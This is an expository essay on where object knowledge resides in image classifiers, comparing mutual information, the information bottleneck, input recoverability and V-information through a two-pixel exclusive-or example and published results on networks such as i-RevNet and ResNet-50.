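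Sorting activations into bins has a similar effect. Suppose the first layer is only the unit with weights of 0.3 and 0.8, which outputs 0, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.1 for the four images. A second layer can compute OR and AND from this one number, with thresholds at 0.15 and 1. Both layers carry 1 bit of label information. If we divide each unit's range into two equal bins, the first layer's lower bin contains (0, 0) and (1, 0), and its upper bin contains the other two images. Each bin has one image with each label, so the estimate is 0 bits at the first layer, while at the second it is still 1 bit.

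This does not violate the data processing inequality. As the review explains, the inequality applies to the exact activations, and each layer's binned values depend on that layer's exact activations. The network does not compute the second layer from the first layer's binned values, so the binned layers do not form a Markov chain, and the inequality does not prevent a later binned layer from containing more information than an earlier one.

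Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) report a more complicated rise in *How Vision Becomes Language*, a study of two versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. At each layer, they averaged the image tokens into one list of numbers and the question tokens into another. They compressed both lists and estimated how much information about a target variable each carried that the other lacked. The information carried only by the image list peaked early and then declined, while the share carried only by the question list rose steeply in the late layers and made up about 82% of the total at the end.

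Part of this rise may be real. The question tokens are only part of each layer, so they can gain information that the image tokens held before. When Wu and colleagues blocked the attention that carries information from image to question, the image side's share increased, as expected if information normally moves across. But the network does not compute one layer's averages from the previous layer's averages, so the averages do not form a chain either, and even their combined information could rise while that of the full layer fell. Wu and colleagues describe their decomposition as a proxy, and the curves alone are not enough to distinguish information moving between tokens from a change in what averaging and compression preserve.

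### What mutual information can still decide

If a component has zero mutual information with the label, no observer can use it alone to do better than someone who knows only how common each class is. A limited observer's failure is weaker evidence, because the observer may have missed information that was there. A single pixel of the two-pixel image has zero mutual information with the label, but it is still needed, because anyone who knows the other pixel gets the full bit from it. Zero mutual information therefore rules out a component as the sole location of the information, but the component may still be part of a larger one.

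A probe gives only a lower bound on information, so it cannot show that a component carries none. The component's entropy gives an upper bound, since I(T;Y) ≤ H(T). A unit that gives the same output for every image carries no information, and an on/off unit carries at most 1 bit. A network that is right 90% of the time on 1,000 equally common classes must carry at least 8.50 bits about the class at every full layer, so a layer made only of on/off units must have at least nine of them.

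Comparisons between small parts can also be informative, as when the OR unit scores higher than a single pixel. Someone who sees only the OR unit, and guesses label 1 whenever it is on, is right three times out of four, while someone who sees only one pixel is right half the time. Both have two possible values, so the difference in score can't come from a difference in capacity.

The comparison fails once a unit can take many values, which is why the arbitrary unit with weights of 0.3 and 0.8 outscores the OR unit. Computers store only a limited number of digits, but 20 binary digits are enough to give each of a million photographs its own number, and activations are often stored with 32. A unit that only gave each image a different number could therefore carry all the label information in such a collection and score higher than any unit that responds to wheels or fur.

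A defender could insist on using the same few bins for every unit. With two equal bins, the arbitrary unit's score falls from 1 bit to 0. The score would then depend on where the boundary between the bins lies.

### A definition of object information in bits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, use Shannon's measure for a richer kind of object knowledge than a single label. Their subject is binding, the ability to tell which features belong to the same object. A scene with a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one with a blue square and a red circle. They let O be a list that records, for every possible object, whether the scene contains it, and Z a network's representation of the scene. Binding information is then

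I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

A second version subtracts I(F;Z), where F lists the features present. This leaves the information about combinations that the features alone do not supply.

For their main test, Huang and colleagues generated images from eight colours and eight shapes, which make 64 possible objects, and placed 18 objects in each image. The entropy of O on the test images was 39.9 bits. They examined DINOv2-Large, a transformer that produces one token for each patch of an image and another that summarizes the whole image. To estimate H(O|Z), they trained a separate probe for each possible object, gave each probe the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list, and added up the losses.

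On the summary token, linear probes recovered 5.7 bits. Quadratic probes, which can also multiply activations together, recovered 17.9 bits, and deep networks recovered 19.4. Subtracting the information about features left the linear probes with 0.3 bits, so they learned almost nothing about which colour went with which shape. Probes that could attend to all the patch tokens recovered 36.8 bits, or 92% of the total.

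Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information. This conclusion depends entirely on their stated assumption that the deep probe comes close to the true value. The token did not change between the first probe and the third, so 5.7 and 19.4 bits are both lower bounds on the same unknown quantity. The uniqueness argument suggests that this quantity may be much larger. If the network gives different summary tokens to images with different contents, the token determines O and carries all 39.9 bits, even if no probe trained on 39,200 images can recover most of them. The original image carries 39.9 bits by definition, because Huang and colleagues treat O as a function of the scene. The ranking they report comes from the probes, since the formula does not place the summary token below the patch tokens, or the pixels below either of them.

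## The view that knowledge shows in what a layer discards

An image contains information about the lighting, background and camera angle as well as the object's label. A network that names the object has to discard all of this other information at some point, so perhaps its knowledge resides where it does so. On this view, the relevant measure is I(X;T), the information that a component T carries about the whole image X. A low value would indicate knowledge, as long as T keeps the information about the label.

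A classifier's layers can discard much more information about the image than about the label. An uncompressed 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph takes about 1.2 million bits, while identifying one of 1,000 classes takes about 10.

### Analog and digital form

The philosopher Fred Dretske made this kind of loss the mark of cognition in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In his terms, a signal carries a fact in digital form if it carries nothing more specific about the same thing, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "the cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because it also shows how full the cup is and what colour. (The terms have nothing to do with how a camera stores its pictures. The file of a digital photograph carries the coffee in analog form too.)

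Dretske held that perception delivers information in analog form and that cognition begins when a system converts some of it to digital form. The conversion must lose information, because a system that responds differently to every cup has not yet treated any two as the same kind of thing.

In the two-pixel example, the image carries the label in analog form, because it also shows which pixels are white. The hidden layer converts the label to digital form for only half of the images. If OR is 1 and AND is 0, the layer shows only that exactly one pixel is white, which is what a label of 1 means. If the label is 0, the layer still shows whether the pixels are both black or both white. The output carries the label in digital form for every image.

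### The information bottleneck

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed a mathematical version of the idea for neural networks. A good layer should keep all the information about the label and as little other information about the image as possible. One can combine the two aims in a single score,

I(T;Y) − β · I(X;T)

where β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the price of each bit that the component carries about the image. The table gives this score for the exclusive-or network with β = ½.

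| Component | Bits about the image | Bits about the label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One pixel | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| OR unit | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| Hidden layer | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A unit that is always off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden layer scores higher than the pixels on this measure, so it can help locate knowledge, which label information alone could not. The measure works less well on small components. Unless β is below 0.38, a unit that is always off scores higher than the OR unit, which the network needs.

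Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for the same pattern in networks during training. In their plots, information about the label rose in a short first phase, and information about the image then fell over a much longer one. They connected the second phase, which they called compression, with the network's ability to classify new cases. If they were right, one could observe a network acquiring knowledge by tracking how it discards information irrelevant to the label.

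### Why the true quantity hardly moves

In a network without randomness, the image determines T, so I(X;T) equals the entropy of T. If the activations can take any real value, this entropy is usually infinite, because an activation has infinitely many digits and each further digit can reveal more about the image. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights when the inputs are continuous and the activation function is, for example, the hyperbolic tangent.

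An actual experiment uses a finite set of images, so the information is finite, but in such a network it almost always equals the entropy of the image set, at every layer and stage of training. For the 4,096 equally likely inputs that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used, that entropy is 12 bits. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves converged to this constant.

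The curves in the original plots moved because binning depends on the distances between activations. For example, the arbitrary unit outputs 0, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.1 for the four two-pixel images. With bins of width 1, the first three outputs share a bin, so the binned output carries 0.81 bits about the image. Multiplying both weights by 10 changes the outputs to 0, 8, 3 and 11. These fall into four different bins and carry the full 2 bits, even though the unit already gave each image a different output.

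Saxe and colleagues (2018) explained the compression phase by the shape of the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at −1 and 1. As training pushes activations towards these limits, more of them share a bin. ReLU has no upper limit, and their ReLU networks showed no compression. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* reports that Saxe and colleagues found compression in a badly overfitted network but not in a linear one that generalized well, so compression did not go together with good classification. Of the 20 studies that this review compares, five found no compression and nine found mixed results.

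Some networks allow information to be calculated exactly because their activations take only two values and involve chance. The review describes an experiment with one such network, on the same 4,096 inputs, in which information about both the image and the label rose throughout training, with no compression phase. The network was small and of an unusual kind, but its information values did not have to be estimated.

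Goldfeld and colleagues instead made the quantity finite by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, during and after training, so that the noise was part of the network. Small amounts had little effect on accuracy. A handwritten-digit classifier made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and 86 with 0.2.

In a noisy network, I(X;T) roughly measures how many groups of images remain distinguishable despite the noise. The simplest example from Goldfeld and colleagues is a single unit with four possible inputs, three of one class and one of the other. If the four outputs are far apart compared with the noise, the unit carries 2 bits. If training moves the three same-class outputs so close together that the noise hides their differences, only two groups remain, and the unit carries about 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label. Goldfeld and colleagues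 found that both increases and decreases in I(X;T) followed this clustering, and that the clusters became tighter in deeper layers. They also showed that binned estimates measure the same clustering in networks without noise.

The early plots did show a real effect, since activations for images of the same class can move closer together as a network trains, even if they never coincide. But this is a change in distances, and expressing it in bits requires choosing a bin width or a noise level.

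### A bare copy of the label

Even with perfect measurements of both quantities, the information bottleneck would have trouble with ordinary classification, where each image has one correct label. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that in this setting, a representation that only copies the label achieves the best possible score for every β between 0 and 1. Reducing β, which lowers the penalty on image information, therefore does not make a richer representation the unique optimum.

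The best representations with less information are not necessarily interesting either. Suppose a device outputs the correct one of 1,000 equally common classes 90% of the time and otherwise leaves a blank. It carries 0.9 · 9.97 = 8.97 bits about the image and the same amount about the label. A layer that merges the classes into 500 pairs also carries 8.97 bits about each, whether it pairs border collies with golden retrievers or with teapots. We would say that only the layer that pairs similar dogs groups objects sensibly, but the amounts of information are the same in all three cases.

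Kolchinsky and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a network on handwritten digits with a penalty on information about the image. At one setting, the network sorted the ten digits into three clusters. One contained only 1s, another only 7s, and the third all the other digits. Repeated runs at the same setting produced different groupings.

Amjad and Geiger also point out that any one-to-one rearrangement of a layer's values leaves both quantities unchanged, so a layer from which a simple rule can read the label gets the same score as a scrambled version of it. Nor does a layer score better for being robust, meaning that a small disturbance of the image changes its representation little. They list both simple readout and robustness among the things a classifier's representation needs, and the usual reasons for admiring compression seem to depend on these properties.

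### An accurate network that keeps the whole image

All this concerns how to measure loss. Whether a classifier has to lose information before its last step is a separate question, and Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, answered it by building one that does not. Each block of the network splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = b

b′ = a + F(b)

where F is a short stack of convolutions and ReLUs. Anyone who has the output can undo the block, because b equals a′ and a equals b′ − F(a′). F itself does not need an inverse. If a is 5, b is 2 and F squares its input, the block outputs 2 and 9, and 9 − 2² gives back the 5.

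Ordinary networks also lose information when they shrink the image by pooling. The i-RevNet instead moves each 2 × 2 square of positions into extra channels, which reduces the height and width of the grid but keeps every number.

Some ciphers use the same construction with exclusive-or in place of addition, and this version solves the two-pixel problem. If a is X₁, b is X₂, and F leaves its input unchanged, the block outputs X₂ and the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂. The second number is the label, and the two numbers together determine both pixels, so the layer computes the label while keeping all 2 bits of the image.

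Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared them with two established designs, ResNet and RevNet. ResNet uses residual blocks. RevNet uses blocks like those above but also includes some steps that lose information. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong.

| Network | Keeps the whole image until the final stage | Weights (millions) | Top-1 error |
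|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | No | 26 | 24.7% |
| RevNet | No | 28 | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, bijective | Yes | 29 | 26.7% |
| i-RevNet, wider | Yes | 181 | 24.7% |

The bijective version is the strictest test, because every layer before the final stage has exactly as many numbers as the image (150,528). Its error was 1.5 percentage points above RevNet's. The wider version, which first adds channels filled with zeros, matched ResNet but used about seven times as many weights. Discarding information early may therefore help a network of limited size, although Jacobsen and colleagues did not try many settings and expected that more engineering could narrow the gap. Even so, a network without object knowledge could not classify three out of four images correctly among 1,000 classes.

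They also ran the bijective network backwards, from its last invertible layer to the pixels. The average relative error was 3 × 10⁻⁶. Neighbouring brightness levels in a standard image file differ by about 1/255 of the full range, so rounding to the nearest level would normally restore the photograph exactly. The network loses image information only in the final stage, where it averages each channel over all positions, applies a ReLU and computes the class scores.

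Jacobsen and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the activations at each depth, using 100 of the classes. One was linear, and the other gave each image the label of its nearest neighbour. Both became more accurate with depth, with a sharper rise over the last three layers. At the end, the linear classifier did slightly better than the network's own 77% accuracy. A ResNet showed similar progress on the same test, so the classes become easier to separate whether or not the layers can discard anything.

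However, the simple classifiers did not read the full layers. To save computation, Jacobsen and colleagues first averaged each channel over all positions, which discards most of the numbers. Later layers have more averages because the network moves positions into channels. The bijective network has 12 channels after the first reduction in size and 3,072 at the end. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from giving the later classifiers more numbers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the final averages worked almost as well after Jacobsen and colleagues reduced them to their 200 or so directions of greatest variation.

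### Directions that shrink

A defender of compression can reply that the i-RevNet keeps much of the image only in a technical sense. Jacobsen and colleagues examined how small changes to a photograph affect the last invertible layer. The photograph can change in 150,528 independent directions, each with a singular value that measures how far a change of fixed size moves the activations. In a typical case, the squares of the 1,000 largest singular values made up 80% of the sum of all the squares, and those of the 10,000 largest made up 97%.

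On average, a change in one of the leading 1,000 directions moves the activations about 60 times as far as an equal change in one of the roughly 140,000 weakest. The network never gives two images exactly the same activations, but it brings many of them close together, and noise could make those indistinguishable. Suppose the image varies equally in all directions and the noise is a tenth as large as the variation that reaches the layer from a leading direction. Each leading direction then carries ½ log₂(1 + 10²) = 3.3 bits, and each of the weakest carries about 0.02 bits.

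This is a good reason to care about distances as well as exact mutual information. But the only disturbance in the i-RevNet is rounding, and the accurate reconstructions show that rounding does not remove the weak directions. Even with the noise in the calculation, the weakest directions together retain about 2,700 bits because there are so many of them.

More noise would remove more of the image, but the result would depend on the amount added. Goldfeld and colleagues partly avoided an arbitrary choice by training their networks with the noise in place. If a network was trained without noise, any added noise is part of the measurement and plays the same role as bin width.

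### Where trained networks lose their input

Some recent studies measure how well a trained model, called a decoder, can reconstruct a layer's input from its output, rather than measuring information in bits. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, whose convolutional layers apply their filters to one small patch of input at a time. For each layer, they collected 40,000 patches and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct them from the layer's output. Recoverability is the share of the variance in new patches that the decoder reconstructs. It applies only to that layer's own input, which is an image only for the first layer, and a better decoder might recover more.

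In seven of the nine networks, recoverability was close to 1.0 at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position, but only 0.1 to 0.4 at the last such layer. The number of directions in which the patches varied, relative to the number of channels the layer had to describe them, predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did, although a plot against depth looks like progressive discarding. In one ResNet, four layers with identical dimensions had recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The second was highest because its patches varied in about half as many directions as those of the other three.

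Spiridonov and colleagues then replaced the trained weights of one layer at a time with random ones and fed the layer the same patches. If discarding showed what a layer had learned, the trained weights should discard much more than the random ones. The team tested 13 networks this way, including four trained on smaller image collections, and the trained weights discarded slightly more in 10 of them. The average difference in recoverability was only 0.103 in the most extreme case, and in one ResNet it was 0.003. Small differences can hide larger opposing effects. In that ResNet, giving the random weights the directions of the trained ones raised recoverability by 0.035, while giving them the trained pattern of inactive units lowered it by 0.022.

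The comparison leaves the rest of the network trained, and that training probably affects the patches that reach the layer. In VGG16, recoverability at the last convolutional layer was 0.98 after training on 10 classes and 0.75 after training on 100. The gap was about the same on average when the layer had random weights, so it came mainly from the patches. The network trained on 10 classes may have removed more of the variation before the patches reached the layer. If so, a layer's input can be almost fully recoverable because earlier layers have discarded so much, and high recoverability is a poor measure of how much of the original image is left.

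Information loss seems to be more localized in vision transformers. *ReMem* (Dong, Gui and colleagues, 2025) investigates why very strong networks often make poor teachers in knowledge distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a large one's outputs. A vision transformer alternates between attention blocks, which exchange information between patch tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Dong and colleagues removed blocks from the top down, retrained the remaining network on a new task, and estimated how much its outputs still revealed about the image. They call this estimate mutual information, but it is based on how well a decoder reconstructs the image.

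Removing attention blocks increased the information roughly in proportion to the loss of accuracy. Removing the topmost MLP blocks increased it much more sharply at first, so these blocks were discarding a lot of information about the image without a matching gain in accuracy. Dong and colleagues attribute this to sparse activity. Similar images activate the same few units in a sparse block, so the block's outputs for them are nearly the same. They also prove a limit on how much information about the image a sparse block's own output can carry. That limit does not apply to the full layer, because a skip connection carries the tokens around the block and adds them to its output.

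Dong and colleagues reduced the weight of the teacher networks' MLP blocks, most strongly at the top, and combined this with a training method that also preserves image information. Averaged over 16 datasets, student accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.3%, while teacher accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.7%. This counts against the view that knowledge lies where networks discard most, which implies that the top MLP blocks would be the best part to learn from. The blocks apparently contribute to the teacher's own accuracy, but some of what they discard is useful knowledge about the images that a student cannot get from the correct labels, perhaps including which other classes an object resembles.

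### Whether the place of loss is the place of knowledge

The data processing inequality applies to image information as well, so image information can only fall or stay level from one full layer to the next, and the output has the least. Since the layers of an accurate classifier hardly differ in label information, the output also tends to have the highest combined score. With 1,000 equally common classes, 90% accuracy and β = 0.1, the output scores at least 8.50 − 0.1 · 9.97 = 7.50. Any layer that carries more than about 25 bits about the image scores less, and 25 bits is very little for a layer that receives photographs. The measure therefore selects the output almost regardless of how the network works.

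For Dretske, a structure in digital form counts as a belief only if it also helps control what the system does. The label finally appears in digital form at the classifier's output, but that alone is not enough to locate the knowledge there. A slip of paper with "cat" written on it carries the label in the same form, and nobody would say the slip can recognize cats. Dretske's standard for information is also stricter than Shannon's. A signal carries the information that something is a cat only if it makes that certain, so an output that is right 90% of the time does not carry that information.

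One could look for the step that discards the most information instead of the layer that retains the least. In the exclusive-or network, the two steps tie. Each discards half a bit, as the image information falls from 2 bits to 1.5 in the hidden layer and to 1 at the output. In the i-RevNet, only the final stage loses information. But that stage is mostly an average and a linear map, and the linear classifiers did much worse when given averages from early layers.

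The problem is clearest in the cipher version of the two-pixel network, where the first block computes the exclusive-or without losing any information, and the last step discards X₂ and outputs the exclusive-or as the answer. If knowledge is measured by information loss, all the object knowledge lies in the last step, even though the first block computes the answer.

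## The view that knowledge lies where a limited observer can use it

In the cipher version of the two-pixel network, the first block leaves the label information and the image information unchanged. It changes only how much work it takes to get the label. Before the block, an observer has to compare two pixels, and afterwards one of the two numbers is already the label. Xu and colleagues measure this difference with V-information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label for an observer who can use only certain prediction rules. This gives a definition of ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues had left undefined.

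### Building the measure

A prediction rule f takes a component's activations t and returns a probability f[t](y) for each class y. It must also return a probability f[∅](y) for each class when it gets no input. The predictive family V is the set of rules the observer may use, such as all rules that turn weighted sums of the activations into probabilities.

Xu and colleagues set one condition on the family, which they call optional ignorance. For every prediction that a rule in the family can make, the family must also include a rule that always makes that prediction, with or without an input. Without this condition, an observer might have to give label 1 a probability of 90% when the first pixel is white and 10% when it is black. If the pixel is unrelated to the label, the average loss is ½ · log₂(1/0.9) + ½ · log₂(1/0.1) = 1.74 bits. Someone who sees nothing and answers 50% loses only 1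 bit, so the pixel would carry −0.74 bits. Optional ignorance prevents this negative value by allowing the observer to ignore the pixel.

The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that the rules in the family can reach, or at least come arbitrarily close to. There is one version without the input and one with it:

H_V(Y) = lowest average of log₂(1/f[∅](Y)) over the rules f in V

H_V(Y|T) = lowest average of log₂(1/f[T](Y)) over the rules f in V

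V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

If the family contains every possible rule, this is Shannon's mutual information. The best rule is then the one that states the true probabilities, and its average loss is H(Y|T). A smaller family may not include that rule. As long as such a family can still state how common each class is, H_V(Y) equals H(Y), and

I_V(T→Y) = I(T;Y) − D

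where D is the average divergence of the best available rule from the true probabilities, as in the equation that Pimentel and colleagues used for their probes. They treated D as a measurement error, to be reduced with a better probe, whereas here it is the information that this observer cannot use.

I_V(T→Y) has an arrow because V-information, unlike mutual information, depends on direction. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. An observer limited to fast computation can therefore use the primes to predict the product, but can hardly use the product to predict the primes.

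### Why processing can raise it

Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover a message from its encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. But a reader, human or machine, who only knows how to process ordinary language can predict the topic from the message and hardly at all from the encrypted text. Decryption then raises the usable information from about zero to a substantial amount. (Varma's one-time pad is different, because without the key even an unlimited observer learns nothing from it.)

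The second example is an image and its label. Computing features from the pixels cannot increase mutual information with the label, yet people train networks to compute features from which a simple classifier can predict the label more accurately. This practice makes sense under V-information.

The data processing inequality fails for a limited observer because its proof assumes that anyone who has the image can also compute T. Any rule for reading T corresponds to a longer rule for reading the image, which first runs the network up to T. If the observer's family of rules doesn't contain these longer rules, seeing T makes new predictions possible. Otherwise, processing cannot help. For example, a weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum, so a linear step never raises the information that a linear observer can use.

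Xu and colleagues also tested the measure on short videos of two handwritten digits that moved deterministically. Every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so they could not use it to recover the order of the frames. When they limited the observer to PixelCNN++, a neural network that predicts an image pixel by pixel, they could recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

### The two-pixel example

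A logistic observer multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds the results and a bias to get a total s. It gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) when the label is 1 and log₂(1 + eˢ) when it is 0.

Suppose the observer sees both pixels. The totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same number as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0), because each pair of images contains each weight once and the bias twice. The two images with label 0 therefore have the same average total, m, as the two with label 1. The loss curves upwards as s changes, so moving two totals apart while keeping their average cannot reduce their combined loss. The average loss over all four images is therefore at least

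½ · log₂(1 + eᵐ) + ½ · log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 1 bit. The observer's best option is to answer 50% every time, so the usable information in the pixels is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

The observer reading the hidden layer can give OR a weight of 2k and AND a weight of −2k, with a bias of −k. The total is k when the label is 1 and −k when it is 0, so the loss is always log₂(1 + e⁻ᵏ). That is 0.45 bits for k = 1, 0.07 for k = 3 and 0.01 for k = 5. Finite weights can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes, but never all the way, so the usable information is 1 bit in the limit.

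| Component | Bits for an unlimited observer | Bits for a logistic observer |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Both pixels | 1 | 0 |
| Unit with weights 0.3 and 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| OR unit | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| AND unit | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Hidden layer | 1 | approaches 1 |
| Output of the cipher block | 1 | approaches 1 |

V-information can therefore locate the knowledge. It scores the hidden layer above both the pixels and the single units, without exempting the pixels from the comparison. The arbitrary unit, which outscored the OR unit on mutual information, falls to 0 because its output is only a weighted sum of the pixels. The OR unit keeps its full score because it has only two values, and a logistic observer can assign any probability to each. One can object that the choice of observer family is arbitrary, since an observer with its own hidden layer could get the whole bit from the pixels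 too.

### Measuring a real classifier

In practice, the observer is a probe. A researcher chooses a type of predictor, such as logistic regression, and records the activations of each component being compared on the same labelled images. The researcher fits a separate predictor of that type to each component's activations, and one more that receives no input and so learns only how common each class is. The researcher must measure each predictor's loss on images that were not used to fit it. A component's estimated usable information is the loss without input minus the loss with that component's activations.

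Most software reports the loss in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits, so a loss of 0.50 nats is 0.72 bits.

The losses in the next table are invented to show the arithmetic. With ten equally common classes, the loss without input is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

| Component | Held-out loss (invented, bits) | Usable information (bits) | Rise from the row above (bits) |
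|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 2.72 | 0.60 | |
| Layer 1 | 2.12 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2 | 1.92 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| Layer 3 | 0.72 | 2.60 | 1.20 |
| Layer 4 | 0.32 | 3.00 | 0.40 |

The same predictors can also score a single image. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, describe this pointwise score as the log of the probability that the fitted predictor gives to the correct class, minus the log of the probability that the predictor without input gives to it. If a probe gives a photograph of a cat an 80% probability of being a cat, and the predictor without input gives 10%, the score is log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits. If the probe gives only 1%, the score is −3.32 bits, which means the observer would have done better without seeing the photograph.

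### Level and rise

The table gives two possible answers to where the knowledge is. The level is highest at layer 4, where the label is most available to the observer. The largest rise, 1.20 bits, is between layers 2 and 3, so the computation between them did the most to make the label readable. An engineer who wants to reuse a layer's activations for another classifier should look at the level. If knowledge is the ability to get from pixels to objects, the rise seems the better guide, because a layer can inherit a high level from the one before. The rise also comes from the computation between two layers, which the weights control.

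However, measuring the rise can attribute a whole calculation to its last step. The hidden units of the exclusive-or network compute two weighted sums, X₁ + X₂ − 0.5 and X₁ + X₂ − 1.5, and then apply a threshold to each. For a logistic observer, the weighted sums still carry 0 bits, because they are linear in the pixels, and the full bit appears only after the threshold. Yet the sums are essential, because applying the same threshold directly to the pixels would leave them unchanged and produce no rise. Treating each sum and its threshold as a single step solves the problem here, but several layers can also prepare a change that the observer can use only in a later layer.

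Some of the rise may also be unrelated to training. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear probes throughout a small, untrained network for handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% with random weights alone, and the largest drop came at the first ReLU. Researchers who want to know what a network learned should therefore compare its rises with those of an untrained copy.

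### How far to trust an estimate

Mutual information is hard to estimate when a layer has thousands of activations. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information is easier, provided that the family is not too rich. If one draws N independent examples and uses them to compute V-information, the result differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B · √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. R is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its rules could fit random noise on N examples. For many families, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. B is a limit on the logarithm of the probabilities, so no rule may give any class a probability too close to zero.

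If every rule gives each class at least 1 chance in 1,000, B is 9.97 bits. With 50,000 images and a confidence of 95%, the second term alone is 0.24 bits. Four times as many images would halve it. The theorem gives a worst-case limit, and the actual error is probably much smaller, but the theorem alone would not show whether the 0.20-bit rise in the invented table is real.

A logistic observer with unlimited weights doesn't meet the condition on B, so the weights need a limit too. In the two-pixel example, limiting k to 5 would lower the hidden layer's score only from 1 bit to 0.99 bits.

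The theorem also assumes that the fitting has found the best rule in the family for the examples. This is realistic for logistic regression, because the fitting cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Frey and Ethayarajh point out that large model families offer no such guarantee, and that the images used to fit a predictor must come from the same distribution as those used to test it. With held-out images the estimate is usually too low, because a rule fitted to a limited sample does somewhat worse on new images than the best rule would. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) also warns that the estimate may be inaccurate if the dataset is too small.

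The shortfall may differ between layers. A layer with more activations gives the probe more weights to fit, so the probe may need more images to find a good rule. Alain and Bengio encountered an extreme case with Inception v3, an image classifier whose first layers have a few million activations each. A single probe on one of these layers would have taken up several gigabytes, so they gave it a random subset of the activations instead.

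### Linear probes on image classifiers

Alain and Bengio started from the apparent conflict between the data processing inequality and the fact that linear classifiers work better on deeper layers. They illustrated their answer with a photograph of a lion, shown both as a picture and as the hexadecimal digits of its file. A person who sees the picture can recognize the lion in time to run away, but a person who sees the digits cannot.

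They then fitted linear probes to ResNet-50, a network with 16 residual blocks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe's error is the share of held-out images it misclassified.

| Place in the network | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| Block 3 | 256 | 0.88 |
| Block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
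| Block 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The error fell at almost every block, although nothing in the training required the intermediate layers to be readable by a linear classifier. As in the tests on the i-RevNet, the probes received only the average of each channel, so later probes had more numbers to use. At the input, averaging leaves three numbers, the mean amounts of red, green and blue, so the error of 0.99 there does not show how well a probe would do with the full set of pixels. But the number of channels does not explain the whole trend. The error fell from 0.77 to 0.51 between blocks 8 and 13 while the number of channels stayed at 1,024, and it barely changed between blocks 7 and 8, when the number of channels doubled.

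These figures are error rates, which can rank layers differently from V-information, which is measured in bits. Take two equally common classes. A probe that always gives the correct class a probability of 60% is never wrong, but it scores only 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 bits. A probe that gives its preferred class a probability of 99% and is right 95% of the time scores 0.65 bits. Accuracy depends only on which class the probe ranks first, while V-information also depends on how much probability the correct class gets. Most published measurements on layers are accuracies, so they describe what a limited observer can do but are not values of V-information.

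Other studies also fit a gradual build-up. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that early layers of vision transformers mainly encode colours and textures, and later ones more specific classes such as objects and animals. *The Emergence of Semantics in Neural Network Representations of Visual Information* reports that when a convolutional network misclassifies an image, the correct class can still be recovered from its intermediate layers. In such cases, the network doesn't use this information for its answer.

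### Usable information during training

*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) measures usable information in bits, as H(Y) minus the held-out loss of a small neural network that predicts Y from the layer. This network is a stronger observer than a linear one because it can do some processing of its own.

Their first task resembles exclusive-or. A network receives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of two targets, one on the left and one on the right. It has to choose the side whose target matches the board's more common colour. The targets swap colours at random, so the board's colour alone doesn't predict the correct side, but the network needs it to find that side. After training, the last layer of a small network contained 1 bit of usable information about the side and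 none about the board's colour, though earlier layers still contained some colour information. Usable information about a variable can therefore disappear by the last layer even though the network needed that variable to reach its answer.

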